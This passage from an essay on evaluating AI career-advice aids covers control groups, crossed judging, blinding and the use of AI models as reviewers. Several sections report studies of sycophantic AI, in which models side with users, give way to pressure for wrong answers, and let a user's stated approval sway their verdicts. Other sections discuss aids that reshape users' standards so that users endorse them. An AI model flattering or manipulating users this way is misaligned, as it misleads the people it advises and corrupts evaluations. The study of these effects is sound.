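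Thirty years later the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men. Her *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) reports that 113 of the 208 treated men who received a questionnaire replied, and two thirds of those said the programme had helped them, for example by keeping them out of trouble. That is about 75 men, or 30% of the 253 in the treated group. Richard Parente, who tracked down and interviewed many of the treated men, told Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that men often praised their counsellors without being asked, and that some thought they would otherwise have gone to prison.

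McCord then compared the two groups. Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, summarizes the differences, all of which favoured the men who had received nothing:

| Outcome | Treated men | Control men | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% | Court records |
| Age at death, among men who had died | Six years younger on average | | Death records |
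| Diagnoses, among men treated in mental hospitals | More serious | Less serious | Hospital records |
| White-collar or professional job | 29% | 43% | Questionnaire |
| Alcoholism and stress-related illness | More | Less | Questionnaire |

The groups were equal on many other measures. The same number in each had convictions, and 9.5% of each group had died. The published results are more mixed than McCord's son has described. On two podcasts, including Doing Good Better's *How?*, he said that the treated men did significantly worse on all seven main measures.

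An evaluator with only the questionnaires from treated men would have reported a success. McCord (2003) concludes in *Cures That Harm* that evaluations relying on clients' expressions of appreciation miss harm, and that only a control group can reveal it. The people who run a programme can be as mistaken as those it serves. Gottfredson describes a school programme in Charleston, South Carolina, in the early 1980s, where between 62% and 94% of the teachers at each school believed that it had improved discipline. Researchers had randomly assigned some pupils to receive individual help and others to go without it. The pupils who got the help showed more problem behaviour in six of the seven schools, though only their higher drug involvement was statistically significant overall. The teachers may have been thinking of another part of the programme, which changed the schools as a whole and did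 show benefits.

### Whether the men's standards had changed

The men's praise for the programme in Cambridge and Somerville need not be self-ratification. Whether the programme had helped them was a question about cause and effect, and they could get it wrong even if the programme had not changed their standards. Most had happy memories of their counsellors, and few can have had a clear idea of how they would have turned out without the programme.

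McCord suspected that the programme had changed what the boys wanted. According to her son, her favourite hypothesis was that well-off mentors passed on values that didn't fit the boys' prospects, such as marrying for love and finding satisfying work, and that the boys were then disappointed by the jobs they could get. In the terms used here, that would be a standard effect that lowers approval. She found some support for a related idea, that the programme had raised expectations which life then disappointed, because the treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. But fewer of them had white-collar jobs, so their complaints may have reflected worse work judged by the same standards. The questionnaire can't separate the two explanations, for the same reason that the career study can't explain its 1.5 points.

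In later work McCord and the psychologist Thomas Dishion studied the summer camps, where boys had time to brag about breaking rules and to reward one another for it, a process researchers call deviancy training. Treated boys who went to camp more than once were more likely than their matched controls to turn out badly, by a ratio of ten to one. But counsellors chose who went, and may have sent boys who were already heading for trouble.

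Gottfredson's research on after-school programmes measured pupils' attitudes directly. In groups whose leaders responded warmly when pupils spoke approvingly of misbehaviour, pupils came to see illegal, violent and risky behaviour as more common and acceptable among their peers than control pupils did. Asking pupils whether they were grateful would probably not have revealed that change.

### What later analyses changed

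The finding of harm is weaker than it once looked. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, note that McCord's 1978 paper did not compare the matched pairs with each other, for reasons that remain unknown. She had failed to trace 26 men, and comparing whole groups could not show whether the missing men differed. Her 1981 analysis did compare pairs, leaving out the 12 with one man missing, and again found harm.

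The 2019 paper by Welsh and colleagues covers deaths to the end of 2017, by which time 446 of the 506 men had died. Across 235 complete pairs, the treated men's risk of having died was 1.05 times that of the controls (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). For death before the age of 40, the ratio was 1.15 (0.55 to 2.43). Neither difference is statistically significant. Welsh told Northeastern University, where he directs the study, that the earlier finding on premature death "might have been a singular event". The new analysis is not an exact retest of McCord's finding, which concerned deaths before 35, because its youngest cut-off is 40. All its estimates still slightly favour the controls. The team had yet to publish its follow-up of the men's criminal records into old age.

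The assignment also involved far fewer independent coin tosses than pairs because, as Gottfredson points out, one toss settled a whole set of eight or nine pairs for most boys. She also reports that when staff cut the caseload, they dropped treated boys who were doing well, along with their matches. That would leave the treated group with its harder cases, while the control group lost boys whose progress nobody had checked. Welsh and colleagues list different criteria for dropping boys, including how cooperative a boy was and how far away his family had moved. After the cut, the treated boys compared worse than the controls on 19 of 20 measures taken before the programme began, though the differences were small.

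An AI trial could go wrong in the same way. If users who settle happily into a new job stop answering the researchers' emails, and the control group doesn't lose the same kind of people, the aid will look worse than it is.

None of the four follow-ups found that the programme had significantly benefited the treated group, so the men's praise was poor evidence of benefit, whether or not the programme harmed them. McCord could establish this because almost everyone, with or without a counsellor, agrees that prison and early death are bad. A career choice has few outcomes that people agree on so widely, so an evaluator comparing the groups' choices has to ask people to judge them.

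### Crossed judging

Suppose the researchers in the career study try crossed judging and write a one-page account of every participant's decision, covering the person's situation, the options, what they chose and what has happened since. They remove names, along with any phrase that sounds like the aid. Each participant then rates ten of these accounts from 0 to 10, five from each group, without knowing which group an account came from. Nobody rates their own. The averages are:

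| | Unaided judges | Aided judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided choices | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Aided choices | 6.2 | 7.5 |

Two of these figures match the ratings that people gave their own choices, 6.0 in the control group and 7.5 among the users. The match is reassuring. It suggests that a page is enough to convey a decision, and that people were not much kinder to themselves than to strangers. The 6.2 is the figure that the original study lacked, E(c1, s0) in the earlier notation, and with it the evaluator can calculate all the effects:

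- Choice effect by the unaided judges' standards: 6.2 − 6.0 = 0.2
- Choice effect by the aided judges' standards: 7.5 − 5.0 = 2.5
- Standard effect on the aided choices: 7.5 − 6.2 = 1.3
- Standard effect on the unaided choices: 5.0 − 6.0 = −1.0
- Interaction: 2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3, which also equals 1.3 − (−1.0)

If the evaluator holds standards at the unaided level, which is the cautious convention, better choices account for 0.2 points of the original 1.5-point gap, or about an eighth, and changed standards account for the other 1.3. If the evaluator holds standards at the aided level, better choices add 2.5 points and changed standards subtract 1.0.

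The interaction is the extra advantage that aided choices get when the judge has also used the aid. If the aid had only made people give higher ratings, there would be no interaction, because adding a point to every rating in the right-hand column doesn't change the difference between its two figures. An interaction could arise if aid users spread their ratings over more of the scale, which would enlarge every difference, but a difference of 0.2 would have to grow more than twelvefold to reach 2.5. More likely, the aid led its users to want a certain kind of job and also helped them get it.

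The four averages would be the same whether the aid had acted like a good mentor or like a salesman who persuades customers that they need a feature and then sells them the only model that has it. Each average measures how highly one set of choices rates by one set of standards, not how good those standards are. Averaging 0.2 and 2.5 to get 1.35 is not neutral either, because it gives half the weight to standards the aid helped to form.

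The evaluator can still say definitely that people who never used the invented aid saw almost no difference between choices made with and without it. Any claim that the aid brought a large benefit depends on preferring its users' standards, and whoever makes that claim should have to defend the preference openly.

### Making crossed judging work

A difference of 0.2 is also hard to tell from zero. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and each cell of the table holds 100 independent ratings. The standard error of either choice effect is √(2 × 2² ÷ 100), or about 0.28, which is larger than the difference itself. The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 2² ÷ 100) = 0.4. An interaction of 2.3 is nearly six times that and very unlikely to be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of the choice effect to 0.1 would take 800 independent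 ratings per cell, and more in practice, because ratings by the same judge or of the same account are not independent.

A more basic objection is that if career choices depend on personal values, strangers' ratings of them shouldn't count. A judge who cares about money will mark down a sensible move to a charity by someone who doesn't. Averaging over many judges partly answers this. Because of random assignment, the unaided judges as a group hold roughly the standards that the users would have held without the aid, so their average rating is a fair estimate of the one the users as a group would have given.

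For individuals, the evaluator can use Cabot's matched pairs. Before the study starts, everyone fills in the form recording their criteria, and the researchers pair people whose decisions and criteria are most alike. A coin toss decides which member of each pair gets the aid. At the end, each judges the other's choice as well as unrelated ones. Nadia's partner might be another accountant who gave 80 points to pay and security and was also thinking of leaving. If he used no aid and thinks her move was foolish, his view deserves more attention than that of a judge who has never cared about security. But he is only a stand-in for Nadia without the aid, since he could have changed in ways that she would not have. When one member of a pair drops out, the evaluator should also drop the other from the comparison, which makes a long study expensive.

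A written account also leaves things out. Nadia knows what it is like to work at the charity, and an unaided judge who has never done such work may underrate it. So the aided judges may differ from the unaided ones because of what the aid told them, or because of the jobs it led them to take. To check, the evaluator can add a third group of judges, who discuss a made-up career decision with the aid but don't change their own lives. If they rate the accounts as the aid's real users do, conversation is enough to change the standards. If they rate them as the unaided judges do, the change probably came from living with the choice. That is easier to defend as learning, although the aid still influenced which experiences the users learned from.

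### Two aids that lean opposite ways

Researchers can randomly assign people to one of two career aids, one that leans towards security and one that leans towards personal growth. They can then test whether an aid changes its users' standards, and also test endorsement as a measure of an aid, by checking whether people who followed opposite advice end up equally pleased.

Suppose people are randomly assigned an aid, and 70% of those with the security aid stay in their old jobs, compared with 40% of those with the growth aid. Then at least 30% of people would stay if given the security aid but leave if given the growth aid. The aid they get doesn't change which option is better for them, so one of the aids would lead them to the worse option, unless both options are equally good for them.

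Six months later, both groups rate their choices 7.5, and so do the people in each group who took the option their aid favoured. Either aid would look like a success if it were tested alone against a control group that rated its choices 6.0. But a high rating is evidence of good guidance only to the extent that good guidance makes a high rating more likely than bad guidance does. Here the ratings were the same for opposite advice, so users' endorsement doesn't show which aid gave better guidance.

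It would be too quick to conclude that both aids manipulated their users. Perhaps staying and leaving really are about equally good for most people who can't decide, as Paul and Sunstein suspect of some life-changing choices. Or both aids may have helped people to make the best of whatever they chose. Crossed judging can narrow this down. These are possible averages, again invented:

| | Choices made with the security aid | Choices made with the growth aid |
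|---|---|---|
| Judged by users of the security aid | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Judged by users of the growth aid | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Judged by the control group | 6.1 | 6.0 |

Each group rates its own choices above the other group's, while the control group sees no difference between the two sets. This is the pattern we would expect if both aids produced self-ratification. If the aids had only helped people carry out their decisions well, the control group would have rated both sets above its own choices, which it rated 6.0.

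If the growth aid's users rated it 7.5 and the security aid's users rated it 6.2, the evaluator would know that endorsement distinguishes the two aids, but not that it ranks them correctly. Growth might be better advice, or it might only be easier to persuade people of.

The drawback of the design is that it deliberately biases real people's decisions. A slanted assistant for writing about standardized tests does little harm, but a slanted career aid could lead someone to lose their pension. Researchers also can't count on a debriefing to undo the influence, since it failed to do so in the writing experiments. The safer version uses decisions that people can easily reverse, such as which evening class to take, and keeps the slant within the range of advice that sensible advisers already give. However, a result about evening classes may not hold for careers.

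### When the control group uses AI too

These comparisons, apart from the one between two aids, assume that the evaluator can find people without an AI aid, which is getting harder. In February 2026 METR published *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, which explains why it could no longer trust a follow-up to its programming trial. Many developers did not want to do half of their tasks without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. METR had also cut participants' pay, which probably discouraged some people from joining. The people and tasks that remained were those for which AI mattered least, so the trial probably understated how much time the tools saved.

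A trial of a career aid would lose a different group, the people who take every serious question to an assistant. They are the least likely to sign up for six months without one, and AI has had the most chance to shape their standards. Volunteers will be more self-reliant or more suspicious of AI, so the evaluator will measure the aid's effect on the people least influenced by it.

People who do join the control group may still use AI. Someone who doesn't get the study's career aid can turn to a general chat assistant instead. The study then compares one AI with another, even if it is reported as comparing an aid with no aid. Luettgau and colleagues made such a comparison deliberately, since their control group also talked to GPT-4o, but about hobbies. Their trial could show what the advice added to a friendly conversation with an AI, but not how either group would compare with people who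 had no such conversation.

Exposure also distorts crossed judging, in a direction that flatters the aid. Suppose 60% of the control group made their career decision alone but had already absorbed the aided judges' standards from other assistants. As judges, they would give unaided choices 5.0 and aided ones 7.5, while the remaining 40% would give 6.0 and 6.2. The control group's averages would then be:

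- Unaided choices: (0.4 × 6.0) + (0.6 × 5.0) = 5.4
- Aided choices: (0.4 × 6.2) + (0.6 × 7.5) = 6.98

By the control group's standards, the choice effect would appear to be 1.58 instead of 0.2, and the standard effect on the aided choices would shrink from 1.3 to 0.52. If the exposed 60% had also chosen as the aid's users did, the choice effect would appear to be about 0.63, still about three times its true value. An evaluator who didn't know about the exposure would credit the aid with better choices, when in fact the judges had come to share the aid's standards.

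The evaluator can ask control participants how much they use AI, which helps if they remember and admit it, and then look separately at the ratings of the least exposed judges. These judges differ from the rest in other ways because nobody assigned them to avoid AI, so this comparison is no longer randomized. If the outside assistants have the same effect as the aid, the evaluator can instead divide the standard effect by the share of the control group without exposure (0.52 ÷ 0.4 = 1.3). However, the evaluator seldom knows that share or whether the assistants have the same effect.

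A waiting list is more practical than a long ban. The evaluator recruits people who want the aid, randomly assigns them to get it now or in three months, and compares the groups in the meantime. Few people would refuse so short a wait, but it leaves no control group for a six-month follow-up. The evaluator could instead give the control group a different kind of help, such as a printed worksheet or an hour with a human careers adviser. This tests whether the aid moves standards more than ordinary advice does, which may be more useful to know, given Ikeda's finding that ChatGPT and an expert had about equal influence on decisions.

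Comparing two opposed aids can show that users' endorsement fails to distinguish between them, even without a group that used neither. But the comparison can't show how far either aid's users have moved from where they would have been without AI. If most popular assistants lean the same way, they and the control group will all have started with standards that already lean that way.

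## Choosing reviewers the aid has not influenced

Crossed judging relies on whoever is in the control group, many of whom may already share the aid's standards. The evaluator can also recruit independent reviewers, people who neither made the choice nor used the aid. The evaluator must first decide who will review, what they will read, whether they will know who had the aid, and whether they will judge by their own standards or by those the user recorded beforehand. Any of these decisions can let the aid's influence back in.

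### How far users and outsiders disagree

Reviewers take time and money, so they are worth having only if they would tell the evaluator something that users would not. The best evidence that they would comes from experiments on flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts, but 11 leading AI models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

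They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of these, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum, without knowing that readers had blamed the writer. They read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the readers. In the other experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either backed them or disapproved. Everyone then rated, on 7-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how people who got the flattering replies differed from people who got the critical ones:

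| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.07 points higher (62%) | 1.34 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.55 points higher (43%) | 1.04 points lower (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.03 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

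People also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. They often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair". If surveyed, they would have recommended it, although in the imagined conflicts it had moved them away from the forum readers' verdict.

The experiments show less than that comparison suggests. No outsider judged the real conflicts that people brought to the live chat, so some of those participants may really have been in the right. The comparison AI also disapproved of what people had done, so part of each gap may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one,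 in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to the flattering AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that flattery alone has a smaller effect than the table implies.

Users also seem to rate an AI lower for being firm. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: an objective one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly flattering one, a strongly flattering one, and a baseline with no special instructions. On a test where a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6%, and the strongly flattering version with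 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a 5-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly flattering one, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the baseline.

Another 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. A grader that did not know which version each person had used found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, even though approval varied between versions. But different people did the rating and the emailing, and the accuracy scores came from a third task, so nobody in the study preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The instructions changed the AI's tone as well as how often it agreed, and people may have objected only to the tone. The two flattering versions got no higher approval ratings than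 the baseline, which was already fairly agreeable, so extra flattery does not seem to increase approval.

### Who should review, and what they should read

Friends and relatives are the obvious reviewers, since they know the user and can often remember what the user cared about a year ago. But they have also heard the user's account of the decision, perhaps many times, and that account may contain the aid's arguments. Users who nominate their own reviewers will also tend to pick friends who approve of the decision.

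An AI aid may also change how users deal with their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a flattering or a neutral AI and then think about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small. In a three-week study with 1,364 people, those with the flattering AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real conversations than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from an AI leads people to expect more from everyone else. If so, the AI would have changed users' standards on a matter they never asked it about, and they would be quicker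 to dismiss a friend's doubts as a failure to understand.

Strangers have no loyalty to the user, but they know only what the evaluator tells them. Career advisers know more about jobs and can spot an option the user overlooked or a false belief about pay, but they have professional tastes of their own. People who faced a similar decision a few years ago fall between the two, although those who are happy with their choice may want others to make the same one. A mixed panel is safer than any one of these groups, provided the evaluator reports each group's ratings separately. An average would hide cases where advisers disapprove and friends approve.

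What the reviewers are shown matters as much as who they are. They need to see the user's situation, the options, the facts available at the time and the choice. They should not see how the user now feels about the choice or the reasons the user now gives for it, because a contented, articulate user can make almost any decision look sensible.

It is harder to decide whether to tell reviewers what happened next. A reviewer who knows that the charity lost its main grant in the fifth month will probably think that Nadia was rash to join, even if nobody could have foreseen the loss. A reviewer who doesn't know this can judge only how well she decided. The evaluator can get both judgments by giving reviewers only the information Nadia had and asking for a rating, then giving them a page on the following six months and asking for another. The evaluator should judge the aid mostly by the first rating,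 because luck affects the second.

### Hiding who used the aid

In medical trials, someone often has to judge how well each patient is doing, and blinding means hiding from that person who received the treatment. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, the medical researcher Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues measured the effect of blinding by reviewing trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had both judged the same outcome. They compared the two sets of judgments within each trial, so that other differences between trials would not affect the comparison.

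*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that, for yes-or-no outcomes that depend on judgment, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, an odds ratio of 0.8, unblinded assessors would typically report an odds ratio of about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.64), a cut of nearly half. For judged outcomes on continuous scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations. The difference disappeared when researchers pooled studies that mixed judged outcomes with objective ones (a ratio of 1.01), which makes sense because an assessor's judgment has little effect on whether a death is recorded.

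A later and broader study, however, found no evidence of an average difference in estimated treatment effects between trials with and without blinding. This study, MetaBLIND, was published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), and its result held whether the blinding applied to patients, the staff treating them or outcome assessors. The researchers thought that blinding might matter less than people believe, or that their method might have missed its effect because the trials differed in other ways or the estimates were too imprecise. They advised trial designers to keep blinding as a safeguard. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) also describes the evidence as inconsistent.

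The Hróbjartsson reviews are the better guide for evaluating an AI aid, because they compared judges of the same outcome and because a rating of a career choice is at least as subjective as anything in those trials. But the direction of the bias may not carry over. Doctors who run a trial usually hope the treatment works, while a reviewer of an AI aid may be an enthusiast or think nobody should ask a chatbot about their life. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied the label, people rated the same reply about two thirds of a point higher, out of 7, when they believed a human had written it. A reviewer who knows that an AI helped could mark a good decision down for that reason alone.

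Users can't be blinded, because they know whether they had the aid. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* found that patients who knew which treatment they were getting exaggerated its effect in their own reports by 0.56 standard deviations overall, compared with blinded patients. If ratings in the invented career study had a standard deviation of 2 points, a bias of that size would account for about 1.1 points of the 1.5-point gap. The figure comes from medicine and may be quite wrong for careers, but it shows that users' belief that they had help could explain most of the gap, even if the aid neither improved their choices nor changed their standards.

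Blinding fails if the accounts reveal who used the aid. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials and found that 44 reported blinded assessors. All 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding, but five of them did not explain how they did it. A simple test of blinding is to ask assessors to guess which treatment each patient had. A trial of a remedy for slipped discs, described in *Study Protocol*, plans to do this at the end and compare the number of correct guesses with the 50% expected by chance.

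Suppose the career study's reviewers read 100 aided and 100 unaided accounts and guess 120 of the 200 correctly. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7, so the reviewers have almost certainly found a clue. The evaluator should ask them what it was. If the clue was wording, such as a suspiciously neat list of pros and cons, someone can rewrite the accounts and recruit new reviewers. If the clue was the choices people made, because half the aided people went to work for charities, rewriting won't help. In that case, the evaluator can check whether the reviewers rated unaided accounts differently when they mistook them for aided ones, which would reveal a prejudice for or against the aid.

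Blinding protects against what reviewers expect of the aid, but not against standards that they already share with its users.

### Whose standards reviewers should use

Like the strangers in crossed judging, reviewers who use their own standards may impose them on Nadia. The forum readers in the flattery study also used their own standards, but they were judging whether one person had treated another badly. The other person in a quarrel has a claim that doesn't depend on the writer's priorities, so outsiders' standards are appropriate for the parts of a decision that affect other people, such as a partner who has to cover the mortgage, even if the user's form never mentions those people.

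For the rest of the decision, reviewers can try to apply the criteria that the user recorded before using the aid. Medical researchers have tested how well people can judge by someone else's values, because relatives often have to decide for patients who can't speak for themselves. Most American states tell them to choose what the patient would have chosen, a rule called substituted judgment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, covers 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen representatives. Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and their representatives guessed their answers. Across 19,526 comparisons, the representatives were right 68% of the time. Those whom patients had chosen themselves did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's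 wishes did not improve accuracy.

Even 68% may flatter them. A study of stroke treatments that shares the review's main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, found 76.5% agreement overall. In one of its scenarios, whether to accept a clot-dissolving drug, 96% of representatives predicted the patient's answer correctly. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so a person who knew nothing about the patient and always guessed "yes" would have done better. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

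- Agreement expected by chance = (0.975 × 0.975) + (0.025 × 0.025) = 0.951
- Kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the study's four scenarios.

In a follow-up analysis, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) used opinion surveys to write a crude rule, which predicted that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In scenarios where both could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the patients' representatives 78.4%. These scenarios were easier than average, but the representatives' personal knowledge of the patient gave them no measurable advantage over the rule.

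Some of the error comes from representatives' own wishes. The representatives in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 5 of 26 experienced representatives said they decided by the patient's best interests rather than by what the patient would have chosen. Researchers disagree about whether conversation helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which representatives did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

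Unlike these relatives, an evaluator's reviewers can read the user's criteria, with definitions and points, instead of guessing. But they can still misread the criteria, which makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose that, by the users' own recorded standards, 70% of aided people and 60% of unaided people chose well. If reviewers classify each choice correctly 68% of the time, they will approve of (0.7 × 0.68) + (0.3 × 0.32) = 57.2% of the aided choices and (0.6 × 0.68) + (0.4 × 0.32) = 53.6% of the unaided ones. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3.6, so the study would need about eight times as many people to detect it. If the reviewers' mistakes also lean towards their own values, a bigger study won't remove that bias.

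The evaluator can reduce these mistakes by asking reviewers for less. They don't need to hold Nadia's priorities in their heads if they only score each job on each of her criteria, as she defined them, and leave the weighting to arithmetic. Suppose the reviewers' average scores are these:

| | Nadia's recorded points | Nadia's present points | Score for the charity | Score for the old post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
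| Pay and security | 80 | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Meaningful work | 20 | 80 | 7 | 4 |
| **Total by recorded points** | | | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| **Total by present points** | | | 6.6 | 4.8 |

The reviewers' 7 for meaningful work at the charity is a partial check on Nadia's own 10, though it may be too low because they have never done the job. With their scores, as with hers, the old post wins on her recorded points and the charity wins on her present ones. So even if sacrifice or pride raised her 10, the result still depends on whether her change of priorities should count.

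The evaluator can test how well reviewers apply other people's criteria by using the forms that everyone completed at the start. Each reviewer reads a person's criteria and predicts how that person rated the options that same day. The evaluator compares the predictions with the real ratings and with a simple guess, such as the average rating for everyone. Reviewers who can't beat the simple guess are probably judging by their own standards.

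### Reviewers who use the same AI

A reviewer who has never opened the aid may still have received its advice by asking the same kind of question of an assistant built on the same model. Some will do this during the review, because someone with forty accounts to read and a form to fill in will be tempted to paste an account into a chatbot and ask for an assessment.

Reviewers will have trouble noticing if the answer is poor. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an AI and then answer again. Helpful AIs always argued for the right answer, and unhelpful ones always argued for a wrong one. When people learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct, a helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback,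 the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. The questions, mostly in physics and probability, had right answers, but nobody will ever tell a reviewer the right answer about Nadia's career. Reviewers are therefore always in the no-feedback condition, where people could not tell good advice from bad.

Shared influence also makes a panel less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, then n reviewers provide as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) reviewers who err independently. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred such reviewers would be equivalent to about two independent ones. They would also agree with one another more than independent reviewers would, and an evaluator could easily mistake that agreement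 for reliability.

Reviewers' own reports of their AI use are no more reliable than the control group's. A better check on AI use during the review is to have reviewers work in a supervised session without other software, and let a random half consult the assistant on the same accounts. The difference between the halves shows how much the assistant changes verdicts, but not the effect of years of earlier use. To look for that effect, the evaluator can put the vignettes with conflicting good points, such as the fascinating job with poor pay, to the assistant many times and to the reviewers once. If the reviewers who use AI most give answers closest to the assistant's, the panel probably shares its leanings, although people may also choose an assistant whose answers already match their views. The evaluator should then give more weight to reviewers who rarely use one, or look for people who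 recorded their views on work before such assistants were common.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models can read thousands of accounts cheaply, and researchers already use them as reviewers. Naveed and Fain had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the emails in their study without telling it which version of the assistant had helped or whether an email was a first or final draft. But OpenAI made both the grader and the model that gave the feedback. If the two models favor the same kinds of emails, people who followed the feedback would score higher even if their writing had not improved, so this shared preference might explain some of the average improvement of 0.3 points out of 5. The comparison between the four versions is safer, since a shared preference would raise the scores for all of them.

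The same study shows how an AI model behaves when someone asks it to judge a person's conduct. Naveed and Fain gave each version 1,591 conflicts, each told once from one side and once from the other, and counted how often it cleared the narrator both times. They also had another model compare each version's feedback on a piece of work with and without a remark from the user such as "I really like" it, and counted how often the remark made the feedback warmer, leaving out ties:

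| Version of the AI | Cleared both sides of the same conflict | Warmer feedback after the user said they liked the work |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19.4% | 65.2% |
| Baseline | 24.6% | 94.7% |
| Mildly flattering | 40.7% | 91.6% |
| Strongly flattering | 62.7% | 90.4% |

If approval in the case file sways an AI reviewer like this, its verdict partly repeats the user's endorsement. Telling the model to be objective helped, but it still cleared both parties in nearly a fifth of the conflicts. Both results come from versions of one small model, so the evaluator should repeat the tests on whatever model they plan to use.

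The evaluator can easily adapt the tests by submitting each account twice, once saying that the person is delighted with the choice and once saying that they regret it, and discarding any reviewer whose rating shifts to match. For family or workplace disputes, the evaluator can submit the other party's version as well. An AI reviewer may also prefer prose or reasoning that resembles its own. To detect this, the evaluator can have a person rewrite some of the aided accounts in plain words and have the aid's model polish some of the unaided ones, without changing the facts. If these rewrites change the ratings, the reviewer is grading style. Using models from several developers is a weaker safeguard because they may all lean the same way, as all 11 did when Cheng and colleagues tested them on general requests for advice. Human reviewers should rate a sample of the same accounts, and the evaluator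 should read the accounts on which they disagree with the models.

### Case files that the aid wrote

Even an ideal reviewer depends on the case file, and the aid is often in the best position to write it because it has the whole conversation and can summarize thirty sessions in seconds. But its summary will describe the decision in the terms it taught the user. If the aid spent months asking Nadia about meaning, it will probably write that she was torn between fulfilling work and a comfortable routine, whereas her form from before the first session describes a choice between security and a risk. A reviewer who reads the summary will approve of her move for the same reason she does.

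Files can also mislead by omission. In the flattery experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that replies from the flattering AI were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A summary of such a conversation might leave out the husband who was counting on Nadia's salary, and the reviewer would have no reason to ask about him.

The aid's summaries also exist only for its users, so the control group's files have to come from another source. This ruins the comparison and lets reviewers tell which group a file belongs to. A human interviewer who has not read the transcripts should write every file, for both groups, to the same template. The interviewer should start from documents that predate the first session, such as the user's form, the job advertisement and the contract, because Nadia will use the aid's vocabulary in an interview.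 Talking to one other person affected by the decision would show what Nadia leaves out.

To find out how much the file affects ratings, the evaluator can have the aid and the interviewer each prepare a file for every user in a sample of aided users, then randomly assign half the reviewers to the aid's files and half to the interviewer's. If reviewers rate the choices 7.1 from the aid's files and 6.0 from the interviewer's, the way the aid presented the choices added 1.1 points to their approval.

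## Choosing how long to wait before asking

The researchers in the invented career study waited six months before asking people to rate their choices, and nothing so far justifies that number. A shorter or longer wait might have produced a different gap between the groups.

Waiting removes some influences unrelated to the quality of the choice. In the week after her last session, Nadia may be so relieved to have decided that she would rate almost anything highly. She may feel that a low score would be ungrateful, especially if the question appears inside the app. The aid's case for the charity is also fresh in her mind, while she last heard the case against it weeks ago.

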